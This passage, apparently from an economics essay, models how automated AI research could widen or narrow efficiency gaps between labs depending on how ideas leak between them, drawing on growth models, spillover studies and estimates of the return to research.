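and after a long time the starting value no longer matters. The long-run efficiency gap is then the compute ratio raised to the power lambda/(1 − lambda − phi), which is r/(1 − r). At r = 0.75 the power is 3, so a lab with twice the compute ends up with eight times the efficiency and 16 times the effective compute. On the shared-stock view it would have twice the effective compute and no more. At r = 0.5 the efficiency gap would be 2, and at r = 0.9 it would be 512, so a modest error in r matters a great deal.

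The gap also takes a long time to reach its limit. If lambda = 0.6 and phi = 0.2, then r = 0.75. If both labs also start at the same efficiency and the smaller one needs six months for its first doubling, the larger lab is about 2.4 times as efficient after two years, 3.8 times after five and 5.1 times after ten. Compute would not stay fixed for ten years, so the limit of eight shows the direction of drift better than it forecasts the gap in any particular year.

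When r is 1 or more, neither the sum nor the gap has a limit. With r above 1, the lab whose A grows faster at the start keeps growing faster, so a lab that starts behind can overtake the leader. A leader with less compute than its rival keeps its lead only if its initial efficiency gap is larger than the rival's compute advantage raised to the power r/(r − 1). At r = 2, a lab with half its rival's compute must start with more than four times the rival's efficiency to stay ahead.

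All of these results weaken if chips are a bottleneck. Under Forethought's square-root formula for research effort, the power falls from r/(1 − r) to r/(1 − r/2). At r = 0.75, twice the compute then gives 2.3 times the efficiency in the long run instead of eight times, and the gap grows without limit only if r is at least 2. If sigma is below 1, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, the power is r and the gap is 1.7 times. Their 27 observations aren't enough to tell whether the gap would be eightfold or 1.7-fold.

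### The objection from outside ideas

Taken literally, the equation describes an unrealistic research organisation whose staff never read a paper or hire from a competitor. It also implies that if two labs have equal inputs, one founded seven years after the other should stay about seven years behind. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, more than seven years after OpenAI, but by January 2025 Amodei, who thought the alarm about it overstated, granted that it had in some respects come close to the performance of American frontier models at lower cost. DeepSeek started from whatever was public in 2023 rather than from nothing.

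In an older example, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that keeps its main improvements to itself, uses its tools to make better tools, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools and by 1968 was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart's team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought the project failed because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart lacked strong enough feedback from each improvement to the next. Full automation of research would supply that feedback, so Engelbart's failure is better evidence about labs today than about labs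 after automation.

Isolation would also make each lab much less efficient. Suppose five labs make equal research efforts on the steady path. Efficiency is proportional to the r-th power of their total effort if they share a stock of ideas, and to the r-th power of a fifth of that effort if their stocks are private. Each isolated lab is therefore a fifth as efficient as it would be with pooled ideas if r is 1, and a twenty-fifth as efficient if r is 2. Secrecy has to hold against well-funded rivals who would gain that much by learning what the lab knows.

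The defensible version of the view is narrower. Labs inherit a common stock and add to it separately, so that old ideas are shared and recent ones are not. The drift results survive this change, since they never depended on where the labs started, except for deciding who wins when r is above 1. A lab can even go on receiving some outside ideas:

dA_i/dt = theta × R_i^lambda × A_i^phi + b

where b is the flow from universities, from companies that publish, and from anyone else who makes ideas public. If b is the same for every lab, it narrows the efficiency gap, because it adds proportionally more to a smaller stock. How much it narrows the gap depends on how large b is next to the lab's own discoveries. Suppose that today the two are equal. If automation multiplies the lab's own flow of ideas by eight and b stays as it is, outsiders supply a ninth of the lab's new ideas instead of half. The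 objection is then strong for today's labs and weaker for an automated one, as long as b really does stay the same. It wouldn't if it included ideas leaking out of rival labs that had automated their research too.

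## The middle view: ideas leak, but partly and late

When a rival lab speeds up, more of its ideas leak out, so an equation for leaks has to include other labs' research instead of assuming a steady flow of outside ideas. It also has to allow for delays. A lab can use some of a rival's results almost at once, because the rival publishes them or its staff talk about them. Other results stay secret for months, until someone hears how the rival did it or works it out.

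### One equation for both extremes

A version of Jones's equation that allows for both is

dA_i/dt = theta × (R_i + f × R_others)^lambda × A_i^phi + delta × (A_L − A_i)

R_others is the combined research effort of every lab except lab i. The fraction f, between 0 and 1, is the share of that effort that helps lab i immediately. A_L is the idea stock of the leading lab. Delta is the leakage rate, the rate at which lab i closes its gap with the leader by absorbing the leader's existing ideas. With a delta of 0.1 a month, lab i closes about a tenth of the gap each month. The last term is zero for the leader.

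If f and delta are both zero, the equation is the private-stock equation. If f is 1, every lab benefits from the whole field's effort, and labs that start with equal stocks have a single shared stock. If their starting stocks differ, a very large delta removes the differences at once.

A large delta is not enough to produce a shared stock. Suppose followers copy the leader instantly but the leader learns nothing from them, so f is zero. All the labs are then equally efficient, but only the leader's research raises their efficiency. If the leader does a fifth of the field's research and r is 1, every lab ends up a fifth as efficient as it would be if they all pooled their discoveries.

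Even a modest f limits how far a leader can pull ahead. Suppose one lab automates its research and its effort comes to dwarf everyone else's. A follower then has an effective effort of about f × R_L, where R_L is the leader's effort, however little research it does itself. Jones's equation makes A^(1 − phi) grow in proportion to effort raised to the power lambda, so the follower's A^(1 − phi) grows f^lambda times as fast as the leader's. In the long run the efficiency gap approaches

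(1/f)^(lambda/(1 − phi)) = (1/f)^r

If f is one third, the gap is at most 3 when r is 1 and 9 when r is 2. If f is one tenth, it is at most 10 or 100. This limit holds even if the leader's progress accelerates without end, whereas with fully private stocks the gap has no limit once r reaches 1. But the limit holds only because the fraction f leaks without delay.

Economists have built growth models in which firms keep separate stocks of knowledge, for reasons unrelated to AI. Pietro Peretto's models belong to a family that Trammell contrasts with Jones's in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*. In these models, each firm does research on its own product. When the population grows, firms develop more products, so research effort per product and the growth rate stay the same. Trammell noticed that almost all of these models, including Peretto's of 2018, imply that the economy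 could produce unlimited output in almost no time if researchers quickly abandoned most products and concentrated on the few that remained. Any country or large firm could have tried this, and Trammell finds it implausible that none has.

A very low f has a milder version of the same problem. In the earlier example of five equal labs with r at 2, pooling made each lab 25 times as efficient. With f at one third, it would still make each about 4.6 times as efficient. Competition law and the wish to beat rivals could explain why labs forgo such gains, but the larger the gain, the stranger it is that no lab finds a way to get some of it. This is a reason to doubt that f is close to zero while r is high.

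### A fixed delay or a constant share

The leakage term comes from work on the economic benefits of education. In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, Nelson and Phelps (1966) argued that educated people adopt new techniques sooner. They cited American farming, where better-educated farmers tended to take up profitable innovations earlier. They proposed two models of the lag between the best technology available and the technology in use.

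In one model, every new technique comes into use after a fixed delay, which is shorter where managers are better educated. Applied to two labs, this gives

A_F(t) = A_L(t − D)

where A_F is the follower's stock and D is the delay. Nelson and Phelps were not satisfied with this, because it makes the delay the same however profitable the unused techniques are.

In their other model, the technology in use closes a constant share of its distance to the best available in each period:

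dA_F/dt = delta × (A_L − A_F)

This is the last term of the mixed equation, for a follower that discovers nothing itself. Let G be the efficiency gap, A_L/A_F. Dividing by A_F shows that the follower grows at the rate delta × (G − 1). When the gap is small, it grows more slowly than the leader and the gap widens. When the gap is large, it grows faster and the gap narrows. The gap settles where the two grow equally fast. If the leader grows at the rate g, that happens when

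G = 1 + g/delta

The two models are nearly impossible to tell apart while the leader's pace is steady, but they differ a great deal when it changes. Suppose the leader's algorithmic efficiency triples every year, slightly faster than Epoch's estimate of a doubling every eight months, and the follower is four months behind. Four months is a third of a year, so the leader is 3^(1/3), or about 1.44, times as efficient as the follower. Then the leader automates its research and its growth rate rises tenfold, so its efficiency triples every 1.2 months.

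With a fixed delay, the follower still has whatever the leader had four months ago. The leader's efficiency now triples 4/1.2 = 3.33 times in that period, and the gap becomes

3^3.33 = 38.9

The constant-share version needs a value for delta that matches the starting point. Tripling every year is a continuous growth rate of ln 3, or 1.10 per year, and the gap of 1.44 requires delta = 1.10/0.44 = 2.48 per year, or about 0.21 a month. If delta stays the same and the growth rate rises to 10.99, the gap becomes

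G = 1 + 10.99/2.48 = 5.4

A 5.4-fold gap is ln 5.4/ln 3 = 1.54 triplings. The leader takes 1.2 months per tripling, so the lag is 1.85 months.

In the constant-share version, the follower goes from four months behind the leader to less than two, but its efficiency falls from about 70% of the leader's to about 18%. Someone who tracked only the time lead would think the follower was catching up. The table shows how the efficiency gap widens after the leader accelerates.

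| Months since the leader sped up | Efficiency gap, fixed four-month delay | Efficiency gap, constant share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 39 | 5.3 |
| Long run | 39 | 5.4 |

The two versions look much the same for the first month. An outside observer would need a second or third month of data to tell which one applied, and by then the leader would have made about as much progress as used to take two years.

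### Why the two answers differ so much

The constant-share equation also follows if every idea has the same chance of leaking in any given week, however long the leader has had it. With delta at 2.48 per year, about 5% of ideas leak within a week of discovery, 19% within a month, 56% within four months and 92% within a year. When the leader speeds up, most of its lead consists of very recent ideas, and the follower keeps up by using the few that leaked almost immediately. With a fixed delay, no ideas leak early.

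Even if an idea leaks on the day of its discovery, the follower needs time to hear about it, believe it, write the code and test it. Nelson and Phelps suggested combining their two models, and one way to do so is to give every idea a minimum delay of one month and a constant chance of leaking after that. If this combined model is set to match today's gap of 1.44, the tenfold speed-up widens the gap to about 10, nearly twice the gap without the minimum delay. The follower is then about two and a half months behind. A one-month minimum matters this much because the leader's efficiency more than doubles each month after the speed-up.

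The figure of 5.4 also depends on the follower doing no research of its own, an assumption that makes the gap too narrow. A follower that makes progress by itself needs fewer leaks to stay four months behind, so the same lag implies a lower delta. Suppose that half of the follower's growth today comes from its own research, which keeps adding the same percentage each year after the leader accelerates. Delta is then only 1.24 per year, and the gap widens to 9.4. If nine-tenths of its growth comes from its own research, delta is 0.25 per year, the lag stays at about four months, and the gap reaches 41, slightly more than with a fixed delay.

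So the lag between two labs is weak evidence of how much leaks between them. A follower that copies everything and one that copies almost nothing can both be four months behind. If the leader automated its research, the one that copies almost nothing would fall further behind than the other, unless it could automate too.

Copying may speed up too. If AI systems make a follower ten times faster at finding out, rebuilding and testing the leader's methods, the four months shrink to 12 days and the efficiency gap stays at 1.4. For this to happen, the follower needs AI researchers nearly as good as the leader's, or the leader has to sell access to its own. Every step of copying also has to speed up, including those that wait for chips to become free or for an employee to change jobs.

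### The research it takes to copy

So far delta has been a fixed number, which leaves out how a firm's own abilities affect what it gains from leaked ideas. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it, and argues that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. In one experiment it cites, students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they already knew another language, Pascal. Firms build up this kind of background knowledge largely as a by-product of their own research.

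In the mixed equation, this makes delta depend on the follower's research effort. One simple form is

delta_i = d × R_i/(R_i + c)

where d is the fastest possible leakage rate and c is the effort at which a lab reaches half of it. A lab with no research effort has a delta of zero and learns nothing. The follower in the 5.4 example therefore cannot be literally idle. It needs people who could nearly have made the leader's discoveries, even if they never make any of their own.

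How much research a follower must do itself depends on what it is trying to learn. Cohen and Levinthal expected a firm's own research to matter most where outside knowledge is complex or poorly suited to the firm's needs, and not at all where anyone can understand it without training. A follower needs little research of its own to use DeepMind's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, since a competent engineer can apply it after reading one paper, but much more to use a recipe for keeping a training run stable on a rival's hardware.

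They also doubted that a firm could buy absorptive capacity by hiring people or acquiring another company. Much of what makes technical staff productive is knowledge of the firm's own routines and equipment, which they learn only by working there, and studies had found considerable delays before new staff fitted in. In a field that moves quickly, a firm that stops investing may never recover, which Cohen and Levinthal call lockout. The firm no longer understands which developments matter, so it sees no reason to invest, and the cost of returning rises each year.

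Absorptive capacity also helps to explain why a lab would pay for research when it could learn from its rivals. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, showed that spillovers may encourage research, although economists had usually expected them to discourage it. If a firm must do research to learn from its rivals, its own research is worth more when there is more to learn. A lab might therefore spend heavily on research even if most of its ideas came from elsewhere, so high spending is not good evidence that labs' stocks of ideas are private.

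### Followers that stop catching up

Falling behind makes copying more rewarding, because there is more to copy. It may also make copying harder. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, put both possibilities into one equation for a country's productivity. In the notation used here, and in continuous time, it is

dA_F/dt = n × A_F + delta × (A_L − A_F)

where n is the growth that comes from the country's own innovation. They treat imitation as an investment, like research at the frontier. If delta is constant, a country that innovates little falls behind until the gap is wide enough for copying to make up the difference. After that it grows as fast as the leader.

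In other models that they describe, delta falls as the gap widens, for instance because a more backward country needs more skilled workers to catch up. Some countries then converge and others fall away for good. The same can happen to labs. Suppose that delta is inversely proportional to the efficiency gap, so that a lab twice as far behind, as a ratio, absorbs half as large a share of the distance each month. Copying then adds growth of

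d × (1 − 1/G)

which can never exceed d, however wide the gap. To match a gap of 1.44 while the leader triples each year, d must be 1.10/0.307 = 3.58 per year. That allows a follower that only copies to grow about 36-fold in a year, more than enough to keep up today. But a leader whose efficiency triples every 1.2 months grows about 59,000-fold in a year. The follower falls further behind each month and the gap has no limit.

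Three assumptions about delta thus fit the same starting point and give gaps of 5.4, 39 and infinity. The choice between them depends on whether a lab that is far behind can use what the leader has just found without learning the steps in between. For much of machine learning it probably can. A lab that never used an outdated training method loses nothing by going straight to the current one. Whether it can is less clear for methods that work only at a scale the follower has never reached, or that AI systems devised and no person fully understands.

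The leader's choices also affect the leakage rate. In a growth model by Shi (2025), in *Knowledge Generality, Competition and Growth*, two firms compete in each market and divide their research between general ideas, which others can use, and firm-specific ones, which they mostly can't. The follower's chance of closing one step of the gap in a short period is proportional to

its own firm-specific research + (spillovers from other industries) × (spillovers from the leader) × (its own general research) + h

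The middle term is a product, so the follower gains nothing from the leader's general ideas unless it does general research too. The last term, h, is a fixed catch-up rate that requires no effort. Shi calls it a standard assumption that ensures the model converges, which is a good reason to include it but isn't evidence that real followers catch up automatically.

Leaders in this model prefer firm-specific research to limit what followers can learn. Shi tested this by comparing patents across American states that differ in how strictly they enforce non-compete agreements, which stop staff from moving to competitors. Shi measured a patent's generality by how widely later patents in other fields cited it. Where enforcement was stricter, leading firms produced more general innovations and followers produced fewer. If AI labs behave the same way, a leader that fears leaks will turn to methods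 that depend on its own data, chips and code, and f and delta will fall without any change in secrecy. Patents are weak evidence about methods that labs never disclose, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Wide use of an idea makes it harder to protect. *Intangible capital, non-rivalry, and growth* (Crouzet, Eberly and colleagues, 2022) models a firm that can use the same knowledge in many product lines at once, but the more lines it opens, the faster imitators take them over. Firms respond by opening fewer lines. A lab faces a similar choice. It can keep its best method within a small team, where it is safe but improves only that team's work, or give it to every researcher and risk some of them taking it to a rival. A lab that automates its research might avoid part of this trade-off, since AI systems don't leave to join a competitor, though they might leak ideas in other ways.

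### How fast ideas leaked in other industries

In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield published what he described as the first systematic study of how quickly technical information reaches rivals, using data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and they knew in detail how it worked within about a year of its arrival.

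A one-year delay would be long for AI. If efficiency triples every year, a leader with a one-year lead is three times as efficient as its rivals. If the leader's progress then became ten times faster and the delay stayed at one year, it would be about 59,000 times as efficient. But the firms in the study mostly made physical goods, and there is no particular reason why a method for training a model should take as long to leak as the design of a machine. The finding that carries over best is that secrecy usually failed, and within a time that was short compared with the life of many products. The study also relied on what firms reported, and a firm may not know when its rivals learned something.

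A firm that knows how a rival's product works may still be unable to make it. Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, summarises a study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. He and his colleagues asked firms how much it cost and how long it took to develop each product and then to imitate it legally. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products, and the innovating firms supplied estimates for the other 14. On average, imitation cost 65% as much as the original development and took 70% as long.

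Imitation costs varied widely around these averages. For about half of the products, the imitator spent either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the innovator had spent. For about one in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation, often because the innovator's patents left out know-how it had gained by developing and making related products. This is close to the private-stock view of training large models. Mansfield's data suggest that such cases are real but are the exception.

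Mansfield's ratio of imitation time to innovation time compares firms with similar research methods, none of which was ten times faster than its rivals at everything, so it would be a mistake to rely on a similar ratio for AI labs. If it did hold, copying would speed up along with discovery and the efficiency gap would not widen much, which is the most favourable case for followers.

Published ideas also take time to spread. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to scientific papers to measure how ideas spread through the American economy. Between firms, the most common lag from an idea's publication to its citation was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are much longer than Mansfield's because the citing firm must first use the idea, finish its own work and publish it. AI researchers can cite a paper within weeks, so the lags themselves don't carry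 over to AI. But openly published science may still spread faster than technology, as it did in those data, by about 50%.

Information also passes between engineers. Von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, observed that much of the know-how a firm needs is too specialised to have been published. Engineers must develop it themselves or ask other specialists, and those most likely to know work for competitors. But the movement of skilled people can favour the leader. Aghion and Jaravel report that when American states spend more on education, nearly 40% of the total effect on growth comes from skilled workers moving from less advanced states to more advanced ones. If AI researchers move in the same way, hiring may carry more ideas to the leading lab than away from it.

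The best-known estimate of something like f comes from memory chips. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow (1994) used quarterly firm-level data on seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992 to estimate how much a chip maker's costs fell with its own production and how much with its rivals' production. Costs fell by about 20% for each doubling of cumulative output. A firm learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one more.

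That corresponds to an f of about one third in the mixed equation. Rivals together make many more chips than any one firm does, so a firm can still learn more from them than from its own production. A firm with a fifth of the output, for example, gets 1 unit of learning from itself for every 4 × 1/3 = 1.33 from others. With the same f, five equal labs would each have an effective effort of 2.33 labs, a little under half of the shared-stock figure and more than twice the private one.

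Chips are more prone to spillovers than AI models for several reasons. Chipmakers made nearly the same product, and a rival could buy a chip and take it apart. A company that rents out access to its model over the internet reveals much less. Irwin and Klenow also measured experience with manufacturing, not research. But they found that learning spilled over between countries as much as within them, which suggests that distance and national borders protected firms less than one might expect. They also found that experience with one generation of chips helped little with the next. If know-how about training large models ages as quickly, a follower can skip a generation, and a leader's accumulated experience gives it less of an advantage than it seems to.

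In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen studied American firms in many industries, using data from 1981 to 2001. One firm's research can help other firms by giving them ideas or hurt them by taking their customers, and simple comparisons mix up the two effects. The study measured how similar any two firms were in the technologies they patented and, separately, in the markets where they sold. Two firms can be close in one sense and far apart in the other, so the two effects can be estimated separately. To estimate cause and effect, the study used changes in federal and state tax credits that made research cheaper for some firms than for others.

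Spillovers of ideas were larger than the loss of customers. Research returned an estimated 55% a year to society and about 21% to the firm that paid for it. This is strong evidence against fully private stocks, at least for companies of that kind, since a firm's research clearly made other firms more productive. The estimates don't give a figure for f or delta, because they measure how much spillovers were worth and not how fast they happened. The firms also patented their inventions, and patents are public documents.

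Frontier AI labs are at the extreme of both scales that Bloom and his co-authors use. They work on nearly the same technology, so each can learn more from the others than most firms can from their competitors. They also sell nearly the same product, so each loses more when a rival catches up and has more reason to keep its ideas secret.

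## How the choice of stock changes estimates of the return to research

Most of the results so far change qualitatively when r, the return to research, passes 1. Researchers can't observe r directly, so they infer it from past progress, which requires deciding whose research produced that progress. When they choose a data series for research effort, they therefore assume, often unintentionally, something about how widely ideas spread between labs.

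### Dividing one growth rate by another

On the steady path, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. These are continuous rates, so something that triples every year grows at ln 3, or 1.10. The same record of efficiency, a tripling every year, gives a different r depending on how fast effort grows. If effort also triples every year, r is 1.10/1.10 = 1.0. If effort only doubles, r is 1.10/0.69 = 1.6, and full automation would lead to runaway progress as long as chips were not a bottleneck. If effort grows fivefold, r is 1.10/1.61 = 0.7, and progress would gradually slow even with full automation.

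Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this the naive method and consider it good enough for rough calculations. It works best when both rates have been steady for a while. If effort suddenly starts growing faster, efficiency takes time to respond, and the ratio is too low in the meantime. With lambda at 0.6 and effort now tripling every year, the growth rate of efficiency takes about a year to get halfway to its new steady value. A lab that began hiring quickly last year would therefore seem to have a lower r than it does.

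More elaborate methods fit the whole equation to yearly data, but effort and results usually both grow smoothly, which makes lambda and phi hard to estimate separately. Between 1948 and 2014, American productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, so the ratio gives an r of 0.27. Erdil and colleagues got about 0.25 by fitting a statistical model to the same data. But the two series had a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data provided about as much information about lambda and phi separately as three independent years would have. They could not rule out, at the usual significance level, that measured effort had no effect on productivity.

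Researchers often have to use judgement to decide whose effort to count. In principle, they could try several effort series and keep the one that fits the data best, but Erdil and colleagues report that often no series fits significantly better than assuming that effort does nothing.

### Whose effort to count

A model with a shared stock should compare the effort of everyone who adds to it with the efficiency of the best method known to the field, while a model with private stocks should compare one lab's effort with that lab's own efficiency. If a lab's share of the field's effort never changed, its effort and the field's would grow at the same rate, and the choice of effort series would make no difference. But frontier labs started small and have grown much faster than AI research as a whole. Erdil and colleagues note that narrow measures of effort often grow faster in new fields because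 they start from a lower base. Their example is computer chess, where one could count the people working on the leading chess engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs.

Suppose a lab has 2% of the field's research effort and triples it every year, while everyone else's effort grows by 30% a year. After three years, the lab supplies 20% of the total, which has grown by an average of 39% a year. If efficiency also tripled every year, r is 1.0 when estimated from the lab's effort and 3.3 when estimated from the field's. The difference shrinks as the lab's share grows, and in the fourth year alone the estimate from the field's effort is 2.2. The two estimates differ most in the early years of a boom, and most of the data on language models come from those years.

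Even on the shared-stock view, counting everyone equally is not quite right, because most AI researchers don't work on anything a frontier lab would use. A better series would weight each person's effort by how much it helps the frontier. For a single lab, this weight is f in the mixed equation, the fraction of other people's effort that helps the lab immediately. So we need to estimate f before we can estimate r, and nobody has an estimate of f for AI.

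### Estimates that count the whole field

The best-known estimates for software come from Epoch AI, where Erdil and his co-authors worked, and use the whole-field approach. Forethought collected them in its March 2025 paper and added a rough one of its own for algorithms in general:

| Area | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision (training efficiency) | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 |
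| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles known as Boolean satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The computer vision figure is the most relevant to AI, but it is uncertain, ranging from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch measured effort by counting the people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning, using OpenAlex, a database of academic work. Efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, so an r of 1.4 implies that the number of authors doubled roughly every year. Forethought also mentions a preliminary Epoch analysis in which r was at least as high for language models.

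Counting authors means treating everyone who publishes as a contributor to one stock and leaving out everyone who doesn't publish. Erdil and colleagues warn that such a count can also miss the growth of compute for experiments, which contributes to software progress too. If compute for computer vision experiments tripled every year and mattered as much as people did, total effort grew by about 2.4 times a year, and the estimate of r falls from 1.4 to about 1.05.

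Forethought's estimate shows how much a broad measure of research effort can raise r. An analysis of many kinds of algorithm found that the median kind became 28% more efficient each year on problems with large datasets. Forethought measured effort using American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which grew by about 7% a year between 1970 and 2014. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4. Most of those programmers and graduates never tried to improve an algorithm, and the measure leaves out the rest of the world. Forethought advises readers to be especially cautious about this estimate.

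It then raises the estimates, because they leave out techniques that labs apply after the main training run and improvements that give models new abilities. It suggests that each of these could as much as double r. Its best guess is about 1 to 4, which it cuts to 0.5 to 2 to allow for a fixed supply of hardware. The upward adjustments are doubtful because they add progress made largely inside frontier labs, by people who often don't publish, but still measure effort by counting published authors. If the count misses those people and their numbers grew faster than the number of authors, the adjusted r is too high.

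### A calibration that mixes labs and the field

The most recent estimate, from a September 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, puts r at about 1. They take efficiency growth from Epoch's estimate for language models, which is roughly threefold a year and is based on publicly documented models from 2012 to 2023. They calculate growth in effort as the average growth of research inputs, weighted by what labs spend on each. Staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between about 2022 and 2025, and they use threefold. They measure compute by the worldwide stock of AI chips, which grows about 3.3-fold a year, and round that to threefold as well.

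The efficiency series describes the field, the staff series describes individual labs, and the chip series describes the whole world. The three series cover periods that barely overlap. All three numbers are close to three, which gives an r of 1, but that r is not an estimate for any particular lab or for the field.

The staff figure has a fairly small effect on r because most of the money goes to compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If the number of researchers in the whole field grew by only 20% a year and compute still grew 3.3-fold, total effort would grow about 2.4-fold a year and r would be 1.3. The efficiency figure matters more. The published estimates they list range from 1.5-fold a year for small training runs to tenfold for all software improvements together. If effort triples each year,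 these estimates give values of r from 0.4 to 2.1.

They go on to ask whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, or 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase. This comes from the relationship between the index and training compute, on the assumption that better algorithms help as much as more compute. Acceleration sustains itself if

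r × (percentage rise in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

With r at 1, each index point must raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that its AI model, Claude, made them four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding tool, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that progress is probably not meeting the threshold yet.

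The threshold depends directly on r, and therefore on the effort series:

| Growth in research effort per year | r, if efficiency triples | Required rise in effort per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.7 | 6% |
| 2 times | 1.6 | 10% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 5 times | 0.7 | 23% |

If effort grew by less than about 1.9 times a year, the estimated 9% would already meet the threshold. A whole-field series that counted only people would probably grow more slowly than that, but one that gave compute two-thirds of the weight probably would not. The conclusion is therefore fairly robust to the choice between lab and whole-field series, as long as the series includes compute. It is more sensitive to the efficiency estimate, because the threshold falls to about 7% if efficiency grows tenfold a year.

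In a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They say the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. The lack of a link between labs also matters.

Cunningham and colleagues build several versions of their model, adding shortages of data and compute, AI that is good only at narrow tasks, algorithms that AI improves at different rates, money from a growing economy, and a separate stock of methods for running models. None has a term for ideas passing from one lab to another. The "direct spillover" in their equations is the effect of the existing stock of ideas on the search for new ones, which is phi in Jones's equation. Their plans for future work include several research sectors, such as software and hardware, but not several labs. They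 say that output in the model can stand for an economy's GDP or one AI firm's revenue, but they don't change the stock of ideas to match.

The choice of stock matters when they apply the threshold to one company. They write that Anthropic would meet it if moving from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, a gain of one index point, raised its research productivity by 15%. On the private-stock view, that is the right test, but it requires an r estimated from Anthropic's own efficiency and effort. On the shared-stock view, the whole field's effort has to rise by 15%. If Anthropic supplied a fifth of that effort and nobody else became more productive, its own effort would have to rise by 75% for the same one-point gain. The requirement would be lower if Anthropic's share were larger, or if other labs had equally useful models, as they roughly do.

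### What a lab's own record leaves out

A lab's record of progress includes gains from ideas it learned from others. For example, residual connections, a feature of the transformer that makes deep networks easier to train, came from research on image recognition. A language model lab got them without paying for that research, so the gain is counted in the lab's efficiency, but the work that produced it is not counted in the lab's research effort.

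Ideas from outside make the lab look faster than it would be alone, but they don't always make r look higher. Suppose that a lab's effort triples every year, outside effort grows by 30%, and each now supplies half of the lab's effective effort. Effective effort then grows at the average of the two log growth rates, 1.10 and 0.26, which is 0.68. If the lab's efficiency triples every year, the true r is about 1.10/0.68 = 1.6. Counting only the lab's own effort would give 1.0.

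The estimate of r is instead too high for a lab that grows more slowly than the research it draws on. If the lab's own effort grows by 30% and outside effort triples, the true r is still 1.6, but the estimate from the lab's record is 4.2. A follower that never hired anyone and copied everything would appear to have an infinite return to research. In general, an estimate of r that leaves out relevant outside research is too high if the omitted research grew faster than the research counted, and too low if it grew more slowly. Forethought states the same rule in a footnote about computer chips.

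Economists have met this problem when comparing countries. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates that Porter and Stern made in 2000 for the rich countries of the OECD. In their basic version, one of the two exponents in the equation for new ideas ranged from 0.84 to 1.19. In a version that allowed for international spillovers and for changes in research productivity over time, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.90. The difference is large, but spillovers may not explain all of it, because the second version also allowed for changes in productivity.

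The error in speed always makes a solo sprint look faster than it would be. Take the lab whose effort triples every year and which gets half of its effective effort from outsiders, and suppose automation multiplies its own effort by ten. With lambda at 0.6, a forecaster who credited all of the lab's past progress to its own effort would expect it to go 10^0.6, or 4.0, times as fast. But its effective effort, which includes the outside half, rises from 2 units to 11, so it goes 2.8 times as fast. If it is also cut off from outside ideas, its effective effort rises only to 10 units, and it goes 2.6 times as fast. A lab that got nine-tenths of its effective effort from outsiders and was then cut off would go no faster than before, despite the tenfold increase in its own effort.

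A forecast based on the lab's own record can thus be too high early in a sprint and too low later. For the lab that owes half to outsiders, r appears to be exactly 1, so the forecaster expects efficiency to keep doubling every 1.9 months. If the lab is cut off, the first doubling takes a little under three months. But the true r is 1.6, so progress accelerates as long as chips are not a bottleneck, and the lab overtakes the forecast after about eleven months, at roughly 50 times its starting efficiency. Governments and rivals would have to react before then, while the forecast is still too high. For a slow-growing follower, the errors in the initial pace and in r both make the forecast too high.

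### Data that would separate the two

Estimating the return for one lab requires data on that lab's own efficiency and effort over the same years. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs for most of this: the training compute of models released since 2024, separate counts of researchers and engineers, and spending on experiments and on running AI researchers. The last item has become urgent because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Effort may therefore now be growing much faster than staff and chip figures suggest. If so, an r based on recent effort and older efficiency would be too low.

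Even complete data from one lab would not show where its ideas came from, and the paper's wish list doesn't include this information. Labs could collect it fairly easily, because they already test new training recipes by removing one component at a time to see how much each contributes. For each component, a lab could record whether its own staff found it, read about it, or brought it from another employer, and then add up the efficiency gains by source. The result would miss outside work that only inspired an idea, but it would give an estimate of the share of progress that the lab could not have made alone.

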